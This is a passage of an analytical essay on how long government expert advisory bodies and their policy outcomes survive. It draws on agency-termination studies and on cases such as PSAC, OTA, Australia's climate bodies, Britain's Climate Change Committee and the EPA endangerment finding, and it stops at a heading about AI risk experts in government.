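Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist, made the first serious attempt at such a list in his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He took the 175 agencies that existed inside the main executive departments in 1923 and looked for them again in 1973. He found 148. Only 27 had gone, or about 15% in fifty years. (Writers sometimes quote 27 out of 421, but that total includes agencies founded after 1923 that were still there in 1973 and so could not have been among the dead.)

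Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different answer. He listed 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251, including OTA, had ended by the end of 1997. His paper gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work, *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

The results differ mainly because Kaufman and Lewis started tracking agencies at different ages. Kaufman started with agencies that already existed in 1923, some of them over a century old, so his data omit any agency that began in 1930 and closed in 1950. Lewis tracked agencies from their creation, so his data include those that closed early. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones.

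Kaufman and Lewis also used different definitions of when an agency had ended. Kaufman counted an agency as surviving as long as it remained a recognisable unit, even if its name and duties changed. Lewis used the list of terminated agencies in an appendix to the government's official directory, and left out those that had only changed their names or moved intact to another department. He counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed at once, even if most of its staff carried on elsewhere.

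That rule makes some successes look like failures. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four smaller narcotics agencies. People who wanted tougher enforcement lost those agencies but got one they liked better. In a later paper, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) concedes that he cannot separate such cases from hostile closures. The share of agencies closed by their opponents must therefore be lower than 59%, though nobody has measured how much lower.

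In the 2004 version of the data, the 423 agencies had lasted a median of ten years and a mean of 14.5. True lifetimes are longer, because the data stop at the end of 1997, when some agencies were still open. By this standard OTA, at 23 years, was fairly long-lived. PSAC, at fifteen years, would also have been above the median, but it isn't in the sample because Lewis left out bodies whose only function was to advise. He also left out offices too small for the directory. His results therefore give no direct estimate for committees like PSAC or for a handful of experts in a minister's office, but they are still the best available guide to how much politics and law matter.

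### Party, and age

Lewis mainly uses the *hazard rate*, the chance that a surviving agency ends in the coming year. His 2002 data cover 6,477 agency-years and 251 endings, so the average is a little under 4% a year. The hazard is about 67% higher when the president is from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. In the 2004 paper, the increase is 65%.

The two-thirds increase applies to a hazard that is small to begin with. Agencies spent about 46% of the years in the data under a president of the other party. If the average hazard is just under 4% a year, it is roughly 3% under a president of the same party and 5% under one of the other party. Over a four-year term, about 89% of agencies would survive in the first case and 82% in the second. This rough calculation ignores everything else going on at the time, but it suggests that an administrative agency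 usually outlasts a president of the other party.

Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination is about twice as high when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, because the agency's defenders then hold neither. This risk is highest when unified control passes from one party to the other. Lewis puts the combined increase at 236%, but he seems to have added percentages that his type of model multiplies. Multiplying them gives nearly five times the normal risk. In his simulations, agencies that one party created under unified control were about 20% less likely to last ten years if the other party then had unified control, and 25% less likely to last thirty.

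OTA is an exception, since it closed under divided government, with a Democratic president and a Republican Congress. Divided government protects an agency only if the side that supports it is willing to defend it, and the president had little reason to defend an office that belonged to Congress.

An agency's risk of being ended also changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk starts fairly low, rises for some years and then falls. They were testing an older view that agencies are weakest at birth and grow steadily safer as they collect supporters. They used the same data without temporary agencies, which left 398 agencies, of which 227, or 57%, had ended.

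They explain the rise by how politicians learn. A new agency seldom does anything newsworthy, and when it does, the news tends to be bad. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians who have just paid to set one up would rather wait for a few such reports before deciding. After a few years they have seen enough to close the disappointing ones. The agencies that remain are better on average, or at least better liked.

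The timing of the peak is uncertain. The paper's simplest graph puts it at about five years, and its other models put it anywhere from two to twelve. The abstract gives five years, but the conclusion gives twelve. The pattern remained after controlling for changes of party, which suggests that agencies don't become vulnerable after a few years simply because an election has removed their political allies.

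Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were in less danger of being closed when the government ran a deficit, even though politicians usually say they are closing an agency to save money. Closing an agency costs money in the short run, for severance pay and moving its work elsewhere, and the savings are often small because the government seldom gives up the work. OTA's closure followed this pattern.

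### What a statute adds

Kaufman found no difference in survival between agencies that Congress created by law and those that the executive created. But only 27 of the agencies he studied had ended, so he might easily have missed a difference. Lewis, with nearly ten times as many endings to study, found that agencies created by law were about half as likely as the others to end in any given year.

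Carpenter and Lewis split the executive group further. The figures below come from their estimates, with the yearly risk for an agency created by presidential order set at 100.

| How the agency began | Relative risk of ending in a given year |
|---|---|
| Executive order | 100 |
| Order of a department head | 68 |
| Reorganisation plan sent to Congress | 43 |
| Statute | 35 |

The order roughly matches the number of people who must agree to close the agency. Offices that department heads created survive somewhat better than those that presidents created, although a department head's successor can close them just as easily. The difference may be chance, since the estimate is barely statistically significant, or a small office inside a department may attract less attention from a new White House.

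The benefit of a lower yearly risk builds slowly. In his 2004 simulations, Lewis estimated that a statute raises an agency's chance of lasting fifteen years by 10 to 15 percentage points, and of lasting fifty years by 20 to 30. The advantage is real, but it is far from a guarantee over two or three presidencies.

He also looked at other ways Congress shields agencies from the president. Agencies exempt from the normal White House budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with about 20% for the rest. The difference was smaller for fixed terms, with a 35% chance for agencies whose leaders had them and 25% for those whose leaders did not. Rules that stop one party from holding all the seats on a commission more than doubled the chance. But commissions without such protections did worse than agencies with a single head, perhaps because they had a reputation for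 slowness.

An agency's function also affects its survival. A regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, almost twice that of other agencies. Companies organise themselves around a regulator and its permits, and many would rather keep a familiar one than face something new. Advisory bodies have few clients of this kind, and OTA had few despite its statute, party balance and exemption from White House budget review.

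This protection was uneven under the Congress that closed OTA. According to Lewis, the new Republican majority targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department in 1995. The Geological Survey, founded by law in 1879, survived. The Bureau of Mines, which had a statute from 1910, lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service had no statute, because the interior secretary had created it by order less than two years earlier. It stopped being a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the Geological Survey, so it kept more of its people than the Bureau of Mines did.

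### Advisory committees

The agency studies leave out advisory committees, the bodies most like PSAC. About 1,300 of them existed in 1993, when Bill Clinton ordered his one-third cut. By 1997 there were fewer than 1,000, and the number stayed near that level for the next two decades, so agencies must have set up about as many committees as they ended. Many committees may still have ended in that period, some of them routinely after delivering their reports.

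Trump's order of June 2019 repeated Clinton's demand for a one-third cut and gave agencies until the end of September. It also capped the number of committees without a statutory mandate at 350 across the government. Agencies could count committees they had closed since January 2017 towards the target, and they could ask for exemptions. The order did not apply to panels that advise on the safety of consumer products. The committees closed included one that advised on marine protected areas. Joe Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, which stopped further cuts but did not restore the closed committees.

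The cuts in 2025 went further in some fields. On February 19 Trump ordered several named committees closed, including one on long COVID. About a week later the Commerce Department ended three committees of outside experts who advised on economic statistics and the census. In September the Energy Department closed six committees that advised its physics, computing and other research programmes, one of them dating from the 1960s, and replaced them with one new committee. All of these closures were executive decisions.

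Committees with statutory backing survived but lost their members. In January 2025 the EPA dismissed everyone on its Science Advisory Board and its clean air committee, both required by law. In June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, then appointed new ones. All three would count as successes in a tally of surviving bodies. But for the dismissed scientists and anyone who had relied on their judgement, there was fairly little difference between abolishing a committee and replacing its members.

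The agency studies share this weakness, because Carpenter and Lewis count only formal endings. They argue that agencies seldom survive in name only and that deep budget cuts often come shortly before a real closure. That may be true of agencies with thousands of employees, but an expert office can lose its usefulness much more easily. The federal climate programme had neither authors nor a website for most of the year after mid-2025, yet by their definition it survived throughout.

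### Two Australian bodies, one new government

A cleaner test of a statute's effect would compare two similar bodies, one with a statute and one without, under the same hostile government at the same time. Australia came close to this in 2013.

Julia Gillard's Labor government set up the Climate Commission in 2011 by executive decision. Its members, led by the zoologist Tim Flannery, explained climate science to the public. Parliament created the Climate Change Authority by statute the same year to advise on emissions targets and carbon pricing. Tony Abbott, who had campaigned against Labor's carbon price, won the September 2013 election and took office on September 18. His government closed the Climate Commission the next day.

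Abbott's government also wanted to close the Authority and introduced a bill to do so that November. The bill passed the lower house but not the Senate, where Abbott lacked a majority. In mid-2014 the mining magnate Clive Palmer, whose small party held decisive Senate votes, announced that the party would help Abbott repeal the carbon price but keep the Authority. The Authority survived with a much smaller staff, and its chairman, Bernie Fraser, resigned in 2015. After Labor returned to power in 2022, a new climate law gave the Authority a central role in advising on national targets.

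The Commission mostly spoke to the public and the Authority mostly advised the government, so the Authority may have had more supporters in Parliament. But Abbott did not need Parliament's votes to abolish the Commission, so nobody there had a chance to defend it. Because the Authority was set up by statute, the decision to abolish it lay with the Senate rather than the cabinet, and the Senate happened to disagree with the cabinet. A statute did not save the carbon price, however, which the same Senate voted to repeal.

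The Commission's work also continued after it closed. Flannery and his colleagues reopened within a week as the Climate Council, a charity, with about A$1 million in donations from the public. They had lost their official standing but could do much the same work, since explaining science to the public doesn't require a government post. Advising on a national emissions target is much harder from outside government.

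### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Britain's equivalent of the Authority, the Climate Change Committee, has faced less difficulty. The Climate Change Act of 2008 set it up to advise the government on cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, and requires it to report to Parliament every year on progress. A Labour government proposed the Act, and the House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. The committee has since survived two changes of governing party, when a Conservative-led coalition replaced Labour in 2010 and when Labour returned in 2024.

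The coalition that took office in 2010 set out to close many public bodies. In 2011 it ended the Sustainable Development Commission and the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, neither of which had a statute of its own, but it kept the Climate Change Committee, which had been barely two years old when the coalition took office. The outcome resembles the Australian one, but both coalition parties had voted for the 2008 Act that set up the committee, so they had little wish to close it.

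The Royal Commission also shows that a body can last a long time without a statute. It began under a royal warrant in February 1970 and lasted 41 years. It survived changes of governing party in 1970, 1974, 1979 and 1997, but the change in 2010 led to its end. By the count used at the start of this section, that is again four out of five changes survived.

A British statute gives less protection than an American one, at least formally, because a British government normally controls the Commons and can repeal almost anything, while the House of Lords can only delay repeal for about a year. Lewis cites an earlier argument that governments in two-party parliamentary systems know this, so they protect a policy by delivering its benefits early, spreading them widely and helping the beneficiaries organise. A later government then finds reversal painful even though it has the votes.

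That protection is now weakening in Britain. Kemi Badenoch's Conservatives promised to repeal the Act if they win a majority at the next general election, due by August 2029, according to *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025). Ward, who works at a climate research institute at the London School of Economics, opposes the plan. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes Nigel Farage's Reform UK as a major force in British politics that pushes "anti-net-zero policies".

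The Commons agenda for September 2, 2026 included a motion by the Conservative MP Andrew Bowie to repeal the Act (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Such motions let an MP make a short speech for a new bill, but the bills very rarely become law, so this one did not immediately endanger the committee. The promise to repeal the Act after the election is much more serious. Repeal would remove the committee's legal basis and its duty to report, unless the new law preserved them.

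The Conservatives supported the Act for most of its history, including fourteen years in government. If the committee's future had come to a vote in 2012 or 2019, it would probably have survived with or without a statute. The next election may produce the first governing party that seriously wants to abolish the committee, and a party with a working majority in the Commons could do so within about a year.

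### Cause, or sign of support?

It is hard to tell how much of the better record of statutory bodies comes from the statutes themselves. Congress gives a body a statute when many legislators want it, and some of them, or their successors, will still want it ten years later. Bodies with such broad support would tend to last longer even if the statute gave them no protection.

Lewis addresses this objection by adjusting for each agency's function and size, for whether it was meant to be temporary, and for whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency when it began. Statutory agencies still last longer. But he says the ideal measure would be each agency's support among the people it serves, and nobody had that data for 400 agencies over fifty years. His adjustments are a rough substitute, so support he could not measure probably explains some of the difference between statutory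 and other agencies.

Lewis finds that agencies with fixed terms and party balance last longer, even though Congress or the president must take exactly the same steps to close an agency with or without these features. He takes this as evidence that the features keep an agency's work close to what the average member of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it. He assumes this link rather than measuring it, because no one has a way to score the policies of hundreds of agencies. It is equally possible that Congress gives fixed terms and balanced boards to the agencies it already cares about most.

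The individual cases suggest that support matters more than a statute, though a statute can help in some circumstances. The RAC and Britain's Royal Commission lasted four decades without one because successive governments found them useful or harmless. OTA had a statute and still closed once the few people who controlled its appropriation wanted it closed. The Australian Authority is the best evidence that a statute can help, since the government plainly wanted to close it and would have done so immediately if it could.

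The Authority benefited because the government needed agreement from outside and did not get it. A statute gives a body's supporters time to organise and a vote in which they can stop its closure, but it can't create that support. It helps most where power is divided and the body has supporters the executive does not control, and least where one party controls everything or opponents can cut the body's money or replace its members without changing the law. Lewis's estimate that a statute halves the yearly risk is therefore best read as an upper limit on the statute's own effect.

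## How advice becomes policy, and which policies last

Australia kept its Climate Change Authority but repealed the carbon price that the Authority advised on. The United States closed both the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Office of Technology Assessment, but several policies they had worked on stayed in force. Judging what an advisory post achieved therefore means tracing whether its advice led to a decision and what later governments did with that decision.

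Advisers control very little of the path from advice to policy. Someone in power has to want an answer, or at least tolerate the question. The answer has to reach a person who can act on it, and that person has to accept it. The decision then needs a legal form, an agency has to carry it out, and opponents may challenge it in court.

The advice to create NASA became policy unusually fast. After Sputnik, Eisenhower at first wanted the Defense Department to run all American space projects to avoid duplication, but Killian argued for a civilian agency. On March 5, 1958, Killian and two other officials proposed building one out of an existing aeronautics research body, and Eisenhower approved the plan that day. Congress passed the bill in July, and NASA opened on October 1.

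A White House that doesn't want a finding can stop the process much earlier. In December 2007 the EPA emailed the White House budget office a draft finding that greenhouse gases endangered the public. Officials there knew what the email contained and chose not to open it, so the draft never formally arrived. The EPA issued no finding before George W. Bush left office.

### What it takes to undo a decision

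| Form | What it takes to make | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the Senate | In practice, notice from the president |
| Statute, including one that creates an agency | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of both houses | Another statute |
| Regulation | A proposal, public comments, and a final rule with reasons | The same procedure again, usually followed by a lawsuit |
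| Budget choice | One year's appropriation | The next year's appropriation |
| Executive order | The president's signature | A later president's signature |

Treaties are the hardest decisions to make because 34 senators can block one, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, and no court has stopped them.

Most executive orders outlast the president who signed them, although they are as easy to reverse as the table suggests. Thrower, in *Trump's executive orders can make change*, calls them less durable than laws or regulations. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders, found that presidents had revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%. Some orders fall into more than one of these groups, and half were never altered. In their first year, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders and Obama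 revoked nine of Bush's.

Many orders probably survive because they deal with routine business that no successor cares about, but politics affects how long the rest last. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order's lifespan depends on its own features and on the later political climate. *Between Two Fires* adds that presidents alter fewer orders when they face a hostile Congress or high public disapproval. An order can also last by strengthening the groups that support it. In the mathematical model in *Persistent unilateral action*, a sympathetic president uses an order to strengthen a weak interest group, which may then soften the opposition before the next president takes office.

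Spending programmes tend to last, even though they are funded one year at a time. The University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes a study by Christopher Berry and William Howell of all 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. During its first ten years, a programme had about a 1% chance each year of ending, and a 4 to 5% chance of either ending or changing. At those rates, about 90% of programmes would still exist after ten years, and 60 to 66% would be unchanged. Programmes were more at risk when control of Congress changed, and less at risk once they were about ten years old.

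Congress seldom repeals major laws. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. A law's risk of repeal rises for roughly the first ten years and then declines, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"*.

Amendments are a more common way to weaken a law, though they can also strengthen it. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if different parties had controlled Congress and the presidency when it passed, or if the House and Senate had disagreed widely. They explain that a strong, unified coalition can entrench what it wants, while a diverse one has to compromise. This finding gives some reason to doubt the usual advice to seek support from both parties,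 although a law that Congress often amends may still last for decades.

### What became of PSAC's advice

PSAC's influence is clearest in the case of NASA, because Eisenhower gave up his first view and followed that of his adviser, Killian. *In War and Peace* (Stever 2002) quotes an account that lists NASA among the White House scientists' early accomplishments. But the country would surely have had a large space programme without PSAC, because Sputnik had frightened the public, Lyndon Johnson was holding Senate hearings on space, and the aeronautics body wanted to run the programme. Killian seems to have changed who ran it. NASA is still operating 68 years later.

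According to the account that Stever quotes, the White House scientists were also the first to recommend an arms control agency. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. By then the idea had many other supporters, including Senator Hubert Humphrey and President Kennedy, so it is hard to judge how much the scientists' recommendation mattered. The agency lasted until 1999, when the State Department took over its work. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted this merger, and Clinton agreed to it in 1997, when he needed Helms to allow a vote on a treaty banning chemical weapons.

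The scientists' influence on the 1963 test ban is clearest in its exemption for underground tests. In 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe studied whether the United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests, and its findings helped persuade Eisenhower to open technical talks with the Soviet Union. During the talks, the scientists could not satisfy everyone that they could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty Kennedy signed therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they were easy to detect, but allowed them underground. Garwin regards this as a partial failure because Eisenhower had wanted a ban on all tests.

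Other pressures for the treaty were at least as strong. Parents worried about radioactive fallout in milk, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had alarmed both governments. The treaty is still in force. A country can leave on three months' notice, but the United States has had little reason to, since it has not wanted to test in the atmosphere again.

### Pesticides and carbon dioxide

PSAC's work on pesticides began with Rachel Carson's 1962 New Yorker articles on the damage that pesticides did to wildlife, which Garwin photocopied and handed out at a PSAC meeting. Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT physicist at the meeting, was not worried and said that pesticides gave people the upper hand "until the bugs learn to spray back".

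Kennedy asked for a review, and PSAC published its report in May 1963. The report largely supported Carson and set a goal of ending the use of pesticides that persist in the environment, of which DDT was the best known. It gave her argument official backing while chemical companies were attacking her in public.

The ban on DDT came nine years later. By then Nixon had created the EPA, the Environmental Defense Fund had taken the government to court, and a federal appeals court had ordered the EPA to begin proceedings. After months of hearings, the examiner recommended keeping DDT on the market. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him in June 1972 and cancelled almost all uses. Farmers had already begun to abandon the chemical, partly because insects had become resistant to it. American use had fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 12 million by the time of the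 ban. PSAC helped start this process and made it respectable, but the lawsuit and Ruckelshaus did more to bring about the ban, which is still in force.

In November 1965 PSAC published a report on pollution by a panel led by the mathematician John Tukey. In one appendix, a group led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle warned that burning coal, oil and gas was adding carbon dioxide to the air and could noticeably change the climate by the end of the century. This was one of the earliest official warnings to a president about global warming, but Congress passed no law in response.

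The appendix hardly asked for one, however. Revelle's group wanted better measurements and discussed cooling the planet by scattering reflective particles over the oceans, but it did not propose burning less fuel. Advice of this kind is hard to assess because Johnson had no clear recommendation to accept or reject.

### When public advice did more than private advice

Nixon rejected Garwin's report on the supersonic transport and kept it secret. In March 1971, five months before the government released the report, the House and the Senate both voted to stop funding the aircraft, the Senate by 51 to 46. The report therefore cannot have changed the result. Public testimony by Garwin and other critics may have, since the Senate margin was small enough for many things to have made the difference. Economists had called the project a poor investment, environmental groups had organised against the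 noise, and a late warning that the aircraft might damage the ozone layer got wide attention.

The House voted in May to revive the project, but the Senate refused. A budget choice is easy to reverse on paper, but this one became more and more expensive to undo because Boeing had dismissed its engineers. Restarting the project would have meant hiring a new team and paying for much of the work again, and no American government has tried it. A related rule has had less protection from reversal. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom, and in June 2025 Trump ordered the agency to lift the ban.

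Missile defence is a more ambiguous case. PSAC's yearly secret memos may have helped Eisenhower and Kennedy resist pressure to deploy it, but they did not stop Johnson or Nixon from going ahead. Public testimony came closer to preventing deployment. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop the Safeguard system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favour. Three years later Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union, which limited each country to two sites, later reduced to one.

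The treaty adopted much of the scientists' reasoning, including the idea that limiting defences would help slow the race in offensive missiles. But Nixon and Kissinger thought that building Safeguard had given the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. If they were right, a decision that PSAC opposed helped produce the treaty. The scientists may also have contributed by making missile defence politically difficult to build, but there is no way to test whether the talks would have succeeded if either influence had been absent.

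In December 2001 George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. Congress did not vote on the withdrawal. The treaty had lasted thirty years, and the Senate had approved it by 88 to 2.

### Three laws that followed OTA's work

The House committee that requested OTA's polygraph study in 1983 was worried about the Reagan administration's plans to test federal employees, but the 1988 law exempts government employers and mostly restricts private ones. Even so, the evidence that the study influenced the law is fairly good. OTA had found no scientific support for using the test to screen employees, the law banned most private employers from using it that way, and the committees that wrote the law cited the study. But labour unions, civil liberties groups and psychologists had been campaigning for the same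 restrictions, and many states already had their own. The law is still in force.

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 are still in force. The main evidence on OTA's role in them comes from Peter Blair, the former OTA manager. He told Statecraft that after OTA published an assessment, both sides of the committees treated its staff as their own and asked them to model how particular provisions would affect a given state. Such help can decide the details of a bill, but it rarely decides whether the bill passes. The amendments passed more because of politics. George H. W. Bush had promised a clean air law in his campaign, and George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from acid rain, had replaced a senator from coal-producing West Virginia as majority leader.

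Blair also credits OTA with helping to open the electricity industry to competition. Most utilities had told John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, that the system would fall apart. OTA studied the engineering and found that competition was technically possible if the government introduced it carefully. Congress opened the wholesale market further in 1992, and regulators did so again in 1996. Wholesale competition has lasted, but many states never let households choose their supplier. The pressure for change was already strong because big industrial customers had been demanding cheaper power and new gas turbines had made small plants competitive, so OTA's contribution seems to have been to remove an objection.

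Blair was proud of the agency and had run its energy programme, so he may overrate its importance in both cases. Garwin is more persuasive on Nixon's biological weapons decision because he plays down his own panel's influence. He served on the PSAC panel that studied the subject and writes that its technical points were a small part of what was going on at the time. Nixon surprised the panel by giving up all offensive research as well as the stockpiles. The panel's question about toxins had a clearer effect.

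### The endangerment finding

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate any air pollutant from new cars that, in its judgement, endangers public health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act, and that the agency had to base its judgement on the science. In December 2009, under Obama, the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger the public. This endangerment finding became the basis for federal limits on emissions from cars, and later from other sources.

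The link between advice and decision is unusually well documented for the 2009 endangerment finding, because the law required the EPA to decide on scientific grounds. The agency relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the National Academies and the federal climate programme, including the second National Climate Assessment, published six months earlier. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) nevertheless calls the finding "the direct result" of the Supreme Court's decision. This is partly right, since the science had been nearly as strong in 2007, when the White House left the EPA's email unopened. The court ruling made the question hard to avoid, and the 2008 election brought in a president who was willing to answer it.

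The endangerment finding survived a court challenge in 2012 and Trump's first term. On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed it, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The repeal took effect on April 20 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*).

*The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*, an article in a student law review, divides the EPA's legal case for the repeal into three arguments: that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases as pollutants, that a policy with such large economic effects needs clearer permission from Congress, and that regulating American vehicles would be futile because they account for too little of the warming.

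States, cities, health organisations and environmental groups have sued in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) reports that analysts think the case will almost certainly reach the Supreme Court, whose membership has changed a great deal since 2007.

The case has moved slowly. According to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026), on April 22 the appeals court set deadlines for preliminary motions and declined to schedule the main arguments until it had dealt with them. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects the court of stalling until a Democratic president can take office in January 2029 and reverse the repeal. He thinks the challengers' motions are probably meant to gain a few months. But one of those motions asked the court to suspend the repeal in the meantime,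 and unless the court does so, delay leaves vehicles unregulated.

On July 29 many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the EPA could redo part of its analysis. In their motion, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton 2026), they said that the EPA had first based its futility argument on a draft report by the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, then dropped the report and substituted a new analysis that used "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". If the court agrees, the EPA's decision to drop the report will have created a new legal problem, because the public had no chance to comment on the replacement.

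By mid-August the court had not scheduled the main briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a site that rejects mainstream climate science. In September the EPA moved to undo more of Biden's greenhouse gas rules. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes the move as legal groundwork for the agency to leave climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it.

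How long the repeal lasts will depend a good deal on which argument the judges accept. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) considers what each argument would mean for future administrations. If the courts hold that the act never covered greenhouse gases from vehicles, a later EPA could not restore the finding with better science, and Congress would have to change the law. If they accept only the claim that regulation would be futile, a later EPA could redo the calculation. So the administration improved its chances of binding its successors by arguing from the statute instead of the science.

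### How officials use expert advice

A congressional committee can cite a report without having learned anything from it. The political scientist David Whiteman examined this problem in a 1985 article, *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making*. He followed a few Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) projects into the committees that were supposed to use them, and interviewed staff about what they had done with the results.

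Whiteman classified the ways committee staff used studies by how far the committee's thinking had progressed. Use was *substantive* if a study helped staff form a position, *elaborative* if it helped them work out the details of a position they already had, and *strategic* if they used it only to defend a position or attack an opponent's.

He found all of these uses. Strategic use was common, especially where the committee was already divided, and studies were more likely to shape a position where conflict was low. He studied too few projects to establish how often each use occurs across Congress, and staff may not remember accurately what first persuaded them. Still, the pattern is plausible and fits OTA's history. The state-by-state modelling that Blair describes sounds like elaborative use, and Democrats used OTA's 1988 report on missile defence strategically when they quoted it to cut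 the programme.

Advice can still affect policy when politicians use it to support positions they already hold. Many of the senators who opposed the supersonic transport had probably made up their minds before they heard Garwin's comparison with fifty jumbo jets, but it gave them an argument to use with undecided colleagues.

In *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977), Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use research, argued that research more often changes how officials think than settles a particular choice. Ideas from many studies gradually reach officials through colleagues, journalists and conferences, and change which problems they notice and which solutions seem reasonable. Weiss called this the "enlightenment" function of research. The officials may not be able to name a single study that influenced them, and Weiss thought it was often a mistake to look for a decision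 that resulted from each report.

Her interviews gave the idea some support. She and Michael Bucuvalas asked more than 150 mental health officials to judge summaries of real research reports. The officials valued sound methods and practical suggestions, but many also saw value in reports that challenged existing policy, even if they could not act on them soon. However, officials may act differently at work from how they answer in an interview.

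The 1965 warning on carbon dioxide may well have had this slow kind of influence. It led to no law, but Revelle went on to teach Al Gore at Harvard, and Gore later held the Senate hearing at which Hansen disowned the White House's edits. The warning also put the subject on the government's list of things to measure, decades before the EPA had to decide whether greenhouse gases were dangerous.

In a 1979 article, Weiss warned that weak or outdated findings spread by the same routes as good ones, and that the result could be "endarkenment". It is also very hard to test whether advice changed how people think. Almost any adviser whose recommendations were not adopted can claim that it did, and the longer the delay, the more other causes there are. Gore might well have taken up climate change without Revelle, since other scientists were saying the same things by the 1980s.

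### The tally

| Advice | Decision | Best evidence of a link | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian space agency | NASA, 1958 | Eisenhower changed his mind | In operation |
| Arms control agency | Statute, 1961 | Scientists proposed it early | Merged into the State Department, 1999 |
| Test ban | Treaty, 1963 | Limits of detection shaped the terms | In force |
| Fewer persistent pesticides | DDT ban, 1972 | PSAC's published report | In force |
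| Carbon dioxide warning | None | None | No law followed |
| End the supersonic transport | Funding stopped, 1971 | Public testimony before a close vote | Never revived |
| No missile defence | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Shared reasoning | US left in 2002 |
| Doubts about lie detectors | Statute, 1988 | Committees cited the study | In force |
| Air pollution analysis | Statute, 1990 | An insider's account | In force |
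| Electricity competition is feasible | Statute, 1992 | An insider's account | In force |
| Greenhouse gases are dangerous | Regulatory finding, 2009 | The agency's written record | Repealed 2026, in court |

Ten of these eleven pieces of advice had some connection to a decision, and seven of the ten decisions still stand. Of the other three, ending the arms control agency took an act of Congress, but presidents or their appointees ended the ABM Treaty and the endangerment finding without one. This difference fits the general research on legal forms, though the sample is tiny, and the test ban has lasted over sixty years with no better legal protection than the ABM Treaty had. Later presidents wanted to build missile defences, but none has wanted to resume testing in the atmosphere.

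The five statutes do not fit the pattern Maltzman and Shipan found. Four of them passed when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, in 1958, 1988, 1990 and 1992, and all four survive. The fifth created the arms control agency in 1961, when Democrats controlled both, and that agency has since closed. Five laws cannot overturn a systematic study, and Maltzman and Shipan measured amendments rather than survival. Congress has amended several of these laws. But the examples suggest that a law passed under divided government can keep its main provisions for a long time.

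A policy that clearly came from advice might still have been adopted later without it. *How long do policy changes matter?* measures this using state referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Which side won such a close vote was partly luck, so the policies that passed and those that failed should otherwise be similar. After a hundred years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in place, but so were just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, mostly because the states adopted them within a few decades. Roughly half of the surviving policies would therefore have existed anyway. State referendums differ greatly from secret memos on missile defence, so the share for expert advice could be higher or lower. The DDT ban looks like a policy that would have come anyway, because farmers were already giving up the pesticide, but a civilian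 NASA may not have.

Seven out of ten is also a poor guide to how often advice leads to lasting policy, because these examples are not a random sample. Historians and former advisers remember them because they had results. OTA produced several hundred studies, and the three in the table are among those its defenders like to mention. PSAC's panels wrote many reports, some still obscure, that may have changed nothing. As with the advisory bodies themselves, a fair estimate would need a full list, in this case of every recommendation, and most of those would almost certainly be failures.

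The tally can support the more limited conclusion that a policy's survival does not depend on whether the advisers behind it keep their posts. The arms control agency outlasted PSAC by 26 years, and the ABM Treaty did so by 29. The endangerment finding ended while the government still employed many of the scientists whose work supported it.

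## AI risk experts in government since 2023, set beside the earlier cases

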